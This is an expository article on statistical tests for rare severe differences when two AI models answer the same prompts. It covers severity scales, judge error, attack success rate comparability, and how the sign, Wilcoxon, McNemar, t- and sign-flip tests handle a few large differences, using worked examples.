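# Statistical tests for rare large differences between two AI models scored on the same prompts

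## Paired comparisons of two models, and why rare severe failures are hard to test

A paired comparison of two AI models gives both models the same prompts, scores every output, and analyses the difference between the two scores on each prompt. Developers and outside evaluators use it to check whether a new version of a language model (a system that writes text in reply to a text prompt) is better or worse than an old one. Much of the statistical advice concerns averages, such as which model solves more maths problems or writes more working code. Safety comparisons often depend instead on rare, severe failures. Two models can behave almost identically on nearly every prompt while one of them gives usable help with something terrible on a handful. Those few failures barely change an average over hundreds of prompts, so the usual tests can miss the difference or even favour the worse model.

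Model A is the reference and model B is the one under suspicion. Each output gets a severity score, with higher scores for more harmful outputs. The two models' scores on the same prompt form a pair, and the difference, D, is B's score minus A's. A positive D means that B did worse on that prompt.

### Why both models get the same prompts

Prompts vary widely in how much harm they invite. Almost any model will answer a request for a soup recipe harmlessly, but a request for help with a scam is more likely to get a harmful answer. If models A and B were given different random batches of prompts, B could look worse just because its batch had more scam requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students sitting exams from different years, where the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier exam. The same gap in marks would be better evidence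 of a real difference if both students had sat the same exam.

Subtracting within each prompt cancels whatever the prompt does to both models alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. Write Var for the variance of a model's scores (their average squared distance from their mean) and Cov for the covariance, which is large when the two models' scores rise and fall together. With n prompts,

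variance of the mean difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

When the two models are scored on separate batches of prompts, the covariance term drops out. If their scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between leading models on popular evaluations at 0.3 to 0.7, so pairing can remove much of the noise without requiring more prompts. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of two models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

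Those figures come from capability tests, where models tend to get the same questions wrong. Pairing helps less with a rare failure that only B commits. It still removes the variation in scores that the two models share, but A's harmless answer offsets none of B's failure, which enters D at full size.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the evaluator temporarily assumes is true to see how poorly the data fit it. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that either the null hypothesis is false or something unusual happened. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

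Suppose that models A and B answer five prompts and B does worse on all of them, with differences of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The null hypothesis is that a coin toss decided which model did worse on each prompt, so each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. The five signs then have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Only the all-positive pattern has a total as high as the observed 9, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

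This is a sign-flip test. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that set up software environments, applies it to the score differences between two Gemini models on 14 families of related tasks. It flips the sign of a whole family at once because variants of one task tend to give similar differences. Of the 16,384 possible patterns of signs, 24 gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.0015. With a few hundred independent prompts there are too many patterns to list, so a computer tries a random selection. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), which compares models' answers to prompts with and without language learners' mistakes, uses 10,000 random swaps and computes p as (c + 1)/10,001, where c is the number of swaps that gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

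The five-prompt calculation was one-sided. It counted only a high total as extreme because the suspicion was that B is worse. A two-sided test would also count a total of −9, which would double p to 2/32, or about 0.06, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) state the one-sided test formally in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. Applied to severity, the null hypothesis is that B's true mean is less than or equal to A's, and the alternative is that B's is greater. A one-sided test is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to know whether B is worse, but the evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards doubles the real rate of false alarms.

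A test can raise a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true (a Type I error) or miss a real difference (a Type II error). Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the differences have a variance of 1/9, a test with a 5% false alarm rate requires about 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 percentage points 80% of the time. In safety work, misses matter at least as much as false alarms. A large p-value from a test with little power is very weak evidence that B is safe, because the test would probably have returned a large p-value even if B were unsafe.

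### What is random in a comparison of two models

A p-value is a probability, so it requires a source of randomness. The two main sources are the prompts, which the evaluator may have drawn at random from a larger set, and the models' outputs, which may be generated at random, so that the same prompt gets different answers on different runs. The judge can also score the same answer inconsistently. Miller splits a score into the model's average on that prompt over infinitely many runs and the random deviation of a particular run from that average. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise and the variation between runs prediction noise.

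When outputs and scores are both deterministic, the difference D on each prompt is the same in every rerun. If D is +10, B is worse on that prompt, whatever the p-value. A test can add information only about the wider set of prompts. Wang gives the example of a quiz of 100 true-or-false questions on which A always gets the same 50 right and B always gets the same 52 right. Neither model's answers involve chance, but A could easily have scored higher than B on a different 100 questions, because the number a given model gets right varies by about 5 from one random set of 100 to the next.

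If only the tested prompts matter and the outputs are deterministic, no statistical test is needed because the scores already show how the models differ. Wang regards such cases as exceptional and mentions a driving-theory test with published questions, or a list of important open problems. Most evaluators care about the prompts that users will type next month, and how well a sample supports conclusions about those prompts depends on how it was drawn. If a team wrote its prompts by hand in an afternoon, the results generalize only to other prompts that the team might have written in the same way.

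Sampled outputs allow a test that doesn't depend on where the prompts came from. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same score distribution on each prompt. If so, and if the two outputs are independent draws, "A scored 2 and B scored 7" is exactly as likely as "A scored 7 and B scored 2". The difference could as easily have been −5 as +5, so flipping the signs at random shows how the differences would vary by chance alone. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare one model's outputs on two versions of a prompt. If both versions lead to the same distribution of outputs, the outputs are exchangeable, and shuffling their labels gives a valid p-value.

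This null hypothesis requires the models to be alike on every prompt, so rejecting it doesn't by itself establish that B is worse on average. If outputs are deterministic, a rerun can't turn +10 into −10, so this justification for flipping signs no longer holds. Flipping signs then requires another assumption, that a difference of +d is as common as one of −d in the wider set of prompts. This assumption can fail even when the two models have equal averages. For example, B might be slightly better than A on almost every prompt but very bad on a few, which is the pattern that worries safety evaluators.

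A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, the usual setting for deterministic output. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or word fragment). At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B in this mode and got a different text, from the 58th token on, when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one. Three other batch arrangements reproduced the original text, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such changes to rounding errors, which vary with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, and finds that 32-bit arithmetic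 nearly eliminates the changes.

Even where temperature zero works, it may be the wrong choice. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature zero, since it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Greedy decoding can also miss rare harms because it shows only one continuation per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

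The same scores can lead to different conclusions, depending on what the analysis treats as random. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with each question in 100 phrasings. When they treated every answer to every phrasing as a separate observation, the models were clearly separated. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, to draw conclusions about new subjects, the intervals widened until any of three models could have ranked fourth. The mean difference between any two models was the same in both analyses.

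### The running example

A hypothetical example shows why rare severe failures are hard to test. Models A and B each answer the same 100 prompts, and a judge scores the severity of each output from 0 (harmless) to 10 (most severe).

- On 94 prompts the differences are small, 47 of them positive and 47 negative. They sum to 0 and their squares sum to 94. They also balance in rank: if one orders them by absolute size and numbers them from the smallest up, with ties sharing the average rank, the positive and the negative differences get the same total.
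- On the other six prompts the difference is +10.

The simplest set that fits has 47 differences of +1 and 47 of −1. On this scale, a difference of +10 is possible only if A's output scored 0 and B's scored 10.

The hundred differences add up to 60, so B's mean severity is 0.6 higher than A's. The mean difference would be the same if B were 0.6 worse on every prompt, which would worry few people, but here all of it comes from six prompts. Those six also contribute 600 of the 694 points in the sum of squared differences. The prompts that raise the mean therefore also cause most of the spread, and a large spread makes a mean look unreliable. Counting only the signs of the differences doesn't solve this problem, because B is then worse on 53 prompts and better on 47, and a severe failure counts the same as a trivial difference. The standard tests disagree about these data.

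Small samples make these failures harder to detect. If B fails like this on 6% of prompts in the wider set, another random hundred could easily contain three such prompts, or nine. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of random sets of a hundred prompts would contain none, so no test could detect the failure from those sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are inadequate for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and a hundred pairs falls in that range.

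### Worse on average, worse at worst, or different on particular prompts

"Is B worse than A?" can mean at least three things: B's average severity is higher, B's worst outputs are worse than A's worst outputs, or the two models differ on particular prompts. Which of these matters depends on the decision. The average is a sensible guide when many small harms add up, but a poor one when a single output could do more damage than all the rest together. An engineer who wants to repair B needs the list of prompts on which the models differ.

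In the running example, B has a higher average in the sample, and six prompts stand out. This doesn't establish which model's worst outputs are worse, because the differences alone don't show how severe the scores were. A difference of +1 could come from scores of 1 and 0 or from scores of 10 and 9.

With slightly different scores, the overall average, the average of the worst tenth and the prompt-by-prompt differences can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that A scores 1 and B scores 0 on each of the 94 ordinary prompts, with the six severe ones as before. B's mean is now 0.60 and A's is 0.94, so B is better on average. But B's worst ten outputs average 6, while A's average 1. Or suppose that A scores 10 on six prompts, B scores 10 on six other prompts, and all other scores are 0. The models then have equal overall averages and equal worst-tenth averages, but their scores differ by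 10 on twelve prompts.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models for social harm on the same 901 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), but a higher average over its worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499). No other pair changed order between the two measures, so in these data the average was a decent guide to the worst outputs. Abhishek and colleagues caution that some models with neighbouring scores on the worst-5% measure are statistically indistinguishable, so this reversal may be due to chance.

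When outputs are sampled, a single D of +10 doesn't prove that the models differ on that prompt. Both might give the same very bad answer once in fifty runs, and B may have happened to give it in the run that was scored. Sampling more answers can also reverse a ranking. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each model answered each request only a few times. Beyond 1,000 answers per request the order switched, and at 10,000 Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests, against 63.9% for Qwen.

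## Scoring severity and deciding what counts as one pair

In the running example, the severity scores are given. In a real comparison, the evaluator has to choose a scale, decide how large a difference counts as severe, combine repeated outputs and check the judge's scores. Any of these choices can change which model looks worse.

### Severity scales

A severity score can be a yes-or-no label, a level on an ordered scale, or a number that can take any value in a range, such as an estimated probability of harm. A yes-or-no label is simple, but it can't separate a vague hint from complete instructions. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) graded replies to 480 requests for dangerous biomedical information on four levels: refusal, general concepts, technical detail, and a workflow complete enough to carry out. Qwen 3.7 Max gave technical detail or worse on 64.0% of the prompts, against 49.2%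 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek gave complete workflows more often (5.8% against 4.0%). A single yes-or-no label would have shown only one of these two orderings, though the gap in complete workflows is about nine replies and may be due to chance.

Some scales measure a model's willingness to help, which may be right for studying refusals but doesn't show how much harm an output could do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a human audit of automated judges, uses levels from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and malicious code that wouldn't run can still count as harmful.

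The levels of an ordered scale also need not be equally far apart. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm from 1 to 7. Moving from 1 to 2 means going from no real consequences to a small financial loss or a brief inconvenience, while moving from 6 to 7 can mean going from serious injury to death. D is 1 for both steps, so subtraction treats them as equal. Merging levels also changes the distances. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reduces the eight levels of a Microsoft scale to four, so outputs at the old levels 6 and 7 get the same score, while outputs at 5 and 6 are still one level apart.

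Which model has the higher mean can depend entirely on these distances. In one variant of the running example, A scored 1 on 94 prompts and B scored 10 on the other six, so A had the higher mean, 0.94 against 0.60. If the top level were worth 20 points instead of 10, B's mean would be 1.20 and B would look worse, although the outputs are the same. Ranking the differences doesn't avoid the problem, because the evaluator still has to decide whether a step from 9 to 10 is larger than a step from 1 to 3. An evaluator who wants to use averages should choose scores so that, on a scale from 0 to 10, one output that scores 10 is about as bad as ten that score 1.

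### The threshold for a severe difference

Counting severe differences requires fewer assumptions about the distances between scores, but it requires a threshold. In the running example, any threshold from +2 to +10 picks out the same six prompts. Real scores are often less clearly separated. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. One judge scored the replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10.

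An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the widest gap will raise too many false alarms. Fixing the threshold in advance and basing it on the scale's wording is safer. For example, the evaluator could set it at the lowest level that would stop a release. The evaluator must also decide whether the threshold applies to differences or to outputs, since a difference alone doesn't show how severe either output was. If only outputs at level 8 or above matter, the evaluator can apply the threshold to each output and look for discordant pairs, in which exactly one model's output reaches the threshold.

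### Several outputs per prompt

When each model answers a prompt several times, the evaluator needs to reduce each model's outputs to one score per prompt. A hundred prompts with ten outputs per model make 100 pairs, not 1,000, because repeated answers to one prompt give little information about other prompts. Anthropic recommends using the average over repeated answers as the score for each question. This works for comparing averages, but it can hide a rare failure. If A scores 2 for severity in all ten outputs, while B scores 0 nine times and 10 once, B has the lower average despite its one severe failure.

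| Summary | A | B | D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | −1 | How severe is one answer on average? |
| Maximum | 2 | 10 | +8 | How bad is the worst of ten answers? |
| Share scoring 8 or more | 0% | 10% | +10 points | How often is an answer severe? |

The maximum is the natural choice if an attacker can ask repeatedly and needs only one success. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability p of producing a severe answer, the probability of at least one in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, so both models need the same number of attempts.

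The maximum and the share can also rank models differently. Suppose A always fails on ten prompts out of 100 and never on the rest, while B fails 10% of the time on every prompt. The average share of severe answers is 10% for both. With 50 answers per prompt, A still fails on only ten prompts, but B is likely to fail at least once on 99 or all 100.

Sometimes a pair should cover more than one prompt. The 480 prompts in *BioDisclose* are rewordings of 24 scenarios, so Zhu and colleagues compare models scenario by scenario. They also scored 93 missing answers from GPT-5.6-Sol as refusals. The provider had blocked those requests before the model could reply, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate of detailed answers from 21.5% to about 27%. Counting blocks as refusals makes sense for judging the product that users get, but not for judging the model without its filter.

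### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams, who try to make models misbehave, often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. Researchers use these rates to rank models and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these rankings are unsound and gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

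One condition is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial would violate it by comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one. The other condition is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to estimate. To check both conditions, the evaluator has to specify what counts as a successful attack, which wider set of harmful requests the prompts represent, and what the attacker can do.

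Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling text, had a success rate of 89%. GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 outputs per request, while GCG had one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

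Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling alone succeeds. They sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, to each of 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. In another experiment, raising the temperature increased the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies, because it gave more requests a small chance of success. The success rate of single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

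The measurement isn't valid if the "harmful" prompts aren't harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy, and judged that answering one would be a clear violation, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. If B answers such prompts and A refuses, a judge may record a severe difference when B is only more helpful.

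Validity also fails when the judge makes different errors on different models. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of all requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's outputs. For one model, the judge correctly flags 76% of compliant outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the others, so the measured compliance rate is 46%. For the other model, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The paper also cites a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

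Giving both models the same prompts and the same number of attempts removes much of the incoherence but leaves the validity problems. Chouldechova and colleagues' argument applies to rates, and they exempt red teaming that only looks for examples. One carefully checked output in which B gives usable help with a weapon proves that B can give such help, even if nobody knows how often it does.

### How judge error swamps rare failures

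Suppose A and B each answer 1,000 prompts, and B fails severely on three and A on none. The judge catches all three failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. A then gets about 10 flags and B about 13, of which three are real. Each model's number of false flags typically varies by about three by chance. If the judge's errors on the two models are independent, A gets at least as many flags as B more than a quarter of the time. In the running example, the same judge would add only about one false flag per model to the six real failures.

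Many judges do worse than 1%. Wan and colleagues had one person label the 1,040 replies, and that person found 48 harmful. Four of the eight evaluators made these errors against the human labels:

| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 (2.0%) |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 (2.7%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 (0.6%) |
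| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 (4.5%) |

Another annotator might have labeled some replies differently, but some of the errors are clear. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 replies from Llama-3 that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. By the human labels, the two models were about equally bad: Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 4.2% of requests and Llama-3 to 5.0%. OpenAI Moderation put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, and the HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%.

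Other audits also found many false flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged during attacks on four models and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. Attacks often produce garbled text that confuses judges, so ordinary prompts may cause fewer errors. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs on its own products. Only 24 of 4,002 flags on a test set were real. After the team softened its instructions to the judges, chose a judge model for each type of failure and, for most types, required several runs of the judge to agree, 43 of 88 flags were real.

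Scoring more outputs per prompt raises the chance of a false flag. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 50, so the highest score among 50 outputs will often be a judge error.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, they add noise and shrink the measured gap. Unequal error rates can create a gap from nothing. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the algebra. Write p for a model's true failure rate, α for the share of its harmless outputs that the judge flags, and β for the share of its failures that the judge misses. The measured rate is then too high by

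b = α(1 − p) − βp,

and the measured difference between B and A is off by b for B minus b for A. When failures are rare, this is close to the difference between the two false alarm rates. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of B's harmless outputs and 1% of A's, B gets about ten extra flags per 1,000 prompts, which is more than three times the number of real failures in the example. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the extra flags grow in proportion.

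Crayton's data compare different follow-up prompts rather than different models, and the reference labels come from another language model. The scorer had a high overall F1 score of 0.916 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect), but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between kinds of prompt. One difference of 9.3 percentage points shrank to 2.3 under the reference labels.

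Models can differ in the same way. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that take audio input, reports that its judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, so a model that explains its refusals may get more false flags than one that just declines. A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit violence.

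### Correcting the rates or reviewing the flags

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an estimate that, in the notation above, is

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

For B in the 1,000-prompt example, this gives (1.3% − 1%) / 0.99, or about 0.3%, which is correct. But if the evaluator had estimated α at 1.3% instead of 1%, the answer would be zero. Measuring a 1% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless outputs with human labels, so the method is better suited to common failures than to rare ones. Crayton tried a similar correction with 48 labelled replies per condition and got a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using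 the same correction for both models can mislead if the judge is more accurate on one of them.

For rare failures, it is usually easier to have people read every flagged output, which means about 23 outputs in the 1,000-prompt example. The reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an output, because a reviewer who already suspects B may read its borderline answers more harshly. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. The annotators in *SARSteer* saw neither. The evaluator can pool the flagged outputs from both models, remove any model names, and shuffle in some unflagged outputs so that reviewers can't assume everything they read was flagged. A distinctive writing style may still reveal which model wrote an output. Two reviewers can work independently and then settle their disagreements, as Zhu and colleagues' annotators did.

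Review removes false flags, but it can't recover failures that the judge missed. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only 5 of Llama-2's 22. A perfect review of everything it flagged would have confirmed 17 failures for Llama-2 and 10 for Llama-3. Llama-3 would still have looked safer, although it had slightly more failures by the human labels.

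To miss fewer failures, reviewers could read every output that any of several different judges flags. In Wan and colleagues' data, that would have meant reading 122 of the 1,040 replies, and it would have found at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs is less useful when failures are rare. If reviewers read 300 and find no failures, the true rate among unflagged outputs could still be about 1%.

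The evaluator can also plant known failures and see whether the judge catches them. Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 severe cases, and their final judges caught all of them. But some judges were tested on only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The cases were also deliberately unambiguous, so the judges may miss more of the subtle failures that real models produce.

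## What the standard paired tests do with a few large differences

Five tests are standard for paired scores: the sign test, McNemar's exact test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired t-test and the sign-flip test on the mean. They differ mainly in how much a large difference counts compared with a small one. On the running example, their one-sided p-values range from 0.31 to 0.01.

### The sign test and McNemar's test

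The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. The evaluator sets aside the pairs with D = 0, counts the m pairs that remain and the s of them that are positive, and compares s with the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin:

p = [C(m, s) + C(m, s + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m,

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s pairs out of m. The null hypothesis is that positive and negative differences are equally common. In the running example, 53 of the 100 differences are positive. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so p is about 0.31.

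*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares coding agents that run the same model inside different software. It uses the sign test to compare the share of each task's tests that the agents fix. Its hypothesis, set in advance, was about which agent does better on more tasks, and the sign test needs no assumption about the sizes of the differences. The sign test makes sense for coding tasks, but it is a poor choice for rare severe failures.

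McNemar's exact test is the sign test for yes-or-no scores. Let b be the number of pairs in which only B fails and c the number in which only A fails. The test leaves out pairs in which both models fail or neither does. If each remaining pair is equally likely to go either way, b has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses, so the formula above applies with m = b + c and s = b. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses a two-sided version to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, counting the words that one model reduces to the correct dictionary form and the other doesn't.

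Suppose an output in the running example fails if its severity is 8 or more, and no output in the 94 ordinary pairs scores that high. Then there are six discordant pairs, all against B, and McNemar's test gives p = 1/64, or about 0.016. This is much smaller than the sign test's p-value on the raw scores because the threshold removes the 94 small differences.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test takes some account of size. The evaluator orders the differences by absolute size, numbers them from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If every difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, this total, W, has

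mean = n(n + 1)/4 and variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

With few pairs, a computer can list every pattern of signs to get an exact p-value. With many, W is close to normally distributed.

In the running example, the 94 small differences take ranks 1 to 94, which add up to 4,465. The positive ones contribute half of that, 2,232.5. The six large differences take ranks 95 to 100, which add up to 585, so W is 2,817.5, compared with an expected 2,525. The standard deviation is about 291, so z (the distance from the expected value in standard deviations) is about 1.0, and p is about 0.16. This assumes that few of the small differences tie. If all 94 have a size of exactly 1, a correction for ties reduces the standard deviation to 259 and p to 0.13.

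The Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. Rare severe failures can break that symmetry even when the models have the same average severity. Suppose that B is better by 1 on 90 prompts and worse by 9 on the other ten. The differences add up to zero, but the ten prompts where B is worse have a rank total of 955, more than five standard deviations below the 2,525 expected under the null hypothesis. A one-sided Wilcoxon test of whether B is better would give a p-value below one in a million.

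Neuhof and Benjamini suggest the Wilcoxon test as an alternative to the t-test when the distribution is not normal, "or even symmetric". That advice is wrong for lopsided differences if the test is meant to assess average severity. The choice made little difference on their accuracy data, where both tests gave the same intervals for the models' ranks except when Neuhof and Benjamini treated subjects as the sample.

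### Zeros and ties

Safety comparisons often produce many zero differences, because both models refuse most harmful requests and both refusals get the same score. Zeros have no sign, so the sign test drops them, and they add nothing to the total in the sign-flip test on the mean. The Wilcoxon test has two common ways of handling them. Wilcoxon's own method drops the zeros and ranks the remaining differences. Pratt's method ranks all the differences, including the zeros, then leaves the zeros' ranks out of the total.

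Pratt objected that dropping zeros could move the result in the wrong direction. For the thirteen differences 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18, dropping the zero gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.017. Lowering every difference by half a point makes B look slightly better on every prompt, but the p-value falls to 0.013, which is stronger evidence that B is worse.

When failures are rare, Pratt's method has the drawback of behaving almost like a sign test. With 80 zeros among 100 pairs, the other 20 differences get ranks 81 to 100 instead of 1 to 20, so the largest counts only about 1.2 times as much as the smallest. If those 20 are seven differences of +1, seven of −1 and six of +10, dropping the zeros gives an exact p of about 0.02, Pratt's method gives 0.06, and the sign test gives 0.13. Software packages differ in how they treat zeros by default, so an evaluator who reports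 a Wilcoxon test should also report which treatment it used.

Standard tables of p-values also assume that no two nonzero differences have the same absolute size. Coarse severity scales often produce such ties, so an evaluator using one should apply a tie correction or compute the p-value by flipping the signs of the actual ranks.

### The paired t-test and the sign-flip test on the mean

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by an estimate of its standard error:

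t = D̄ / (s/√n),

where D̄ is the mean of the differences and s is their standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference in the wider set of prompts is zero, or at most zero for a one-sided test. The evaluator compares t with a bell-shaped reference distribution, which is exact if the differences themselves are normally distributed and approximate otherwise. In the running example, D̄ is 0.6, s is about 2.58 and the standard error is about 0.258, so t is about 2.3 and p is about 0.01.

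The sign-flip test on the mean uses the same average, but its p-value is the share of sign patterns in which the differences add up to at least the observed 60. Its null hypothesis, like the Wilcoxon test's, is that the differences are symmetric around zero.

For the simplest version of the running example, with 47 differences of +1 and 47 of −1, the calculation is short. All six large differences stay positive in 1/64 of the patterns. The total then reaches 60 if the small differences add up to zero or more, which has a probability of about 0.54. Exactly five stay positive in 6/64 of the patterns. The large differences then add up to only 40, and the small ones must supply the other 20, which has a probability of about 0.025. The remaining patterns contribute almost nothing, so

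p ≈ 0.54/64 + 6 × 0.025/64 ≈ 0.011.

If the small differences have many different sizes, exact ties with the observed total become rare and p is about 0.010.

### Why the mean does well here

All these tests add up signed weights, so one approximate formula covers them. Suppose that k large differences are all positive and each counts w times as much as an ordinary one, while N ordinary differences cancel out. Then

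z ≈ kw / √(N + kw²).

With k = 6 and N = 94, the sign test has w = 1 and z = 0.6. The Wilcoxon test has a w of about 2, because the average rank is 97.5 for the large differences and 47.5 for the small ones, and its z is about 1.1 with the tie correction. The tests on the mean have w = 10 and a z of about 2.3. The six large differences increase the spread (the kw² term in the formula), but they increase the total even more.

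z can't exceed √k, however large w becomes, and for six failures that limit is 2.45. Increasing each of the six differences from +10 to +100 would lower the p-value of the sign-flip test on the mean only from 0.011 to about 0.008.

The mean's advantage also depends on the ordinary differences being small. If they were +5 and −5 instead of +1 and −1, w would be 2 and the sign-flip test on the mean would give a p of about 0.15. A test on the mean can therefore miss severe failures when the judge is noisy, even if the judge scores those failures correctly. Stephenson's test, a modified rank test, gives the largest differences more weight than Wilcoxon's test does, without using their raw sizes.

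The mean is also sensitive to a single large difference in the other direction. Suppose severity has no upper limit, as when it measures the money an error would cost, and one of the differences of −1 is −60 instead. The total falls from 60 to 1, and the sign-flip test on the mean gives p = 0.5. The Wilcoxon p-value barely changes, because that difference only moves from a middle rank to rank 100.

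| Test | Weight of a +10 relative to a +1 | p, running example | p, one −1 replaced by −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Wilcoxon (few ties) | about 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Paired t-test | 10 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| McNemar's exact test, threshold of 8 | only severe outputs count | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The tests on the mean are working correctly in the last column, because the two averages are almost equal. The evaluator has to decide whether one prompt on which A did terribly should offset six on which B failed. The problem is smaller on a scale from 0 to 10, because the difference for a single pair can't go below −10. A pair with that difference would raise the sign-flip p-value from 0.011 to about 0.04.

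### Why five or six failures are the minimum

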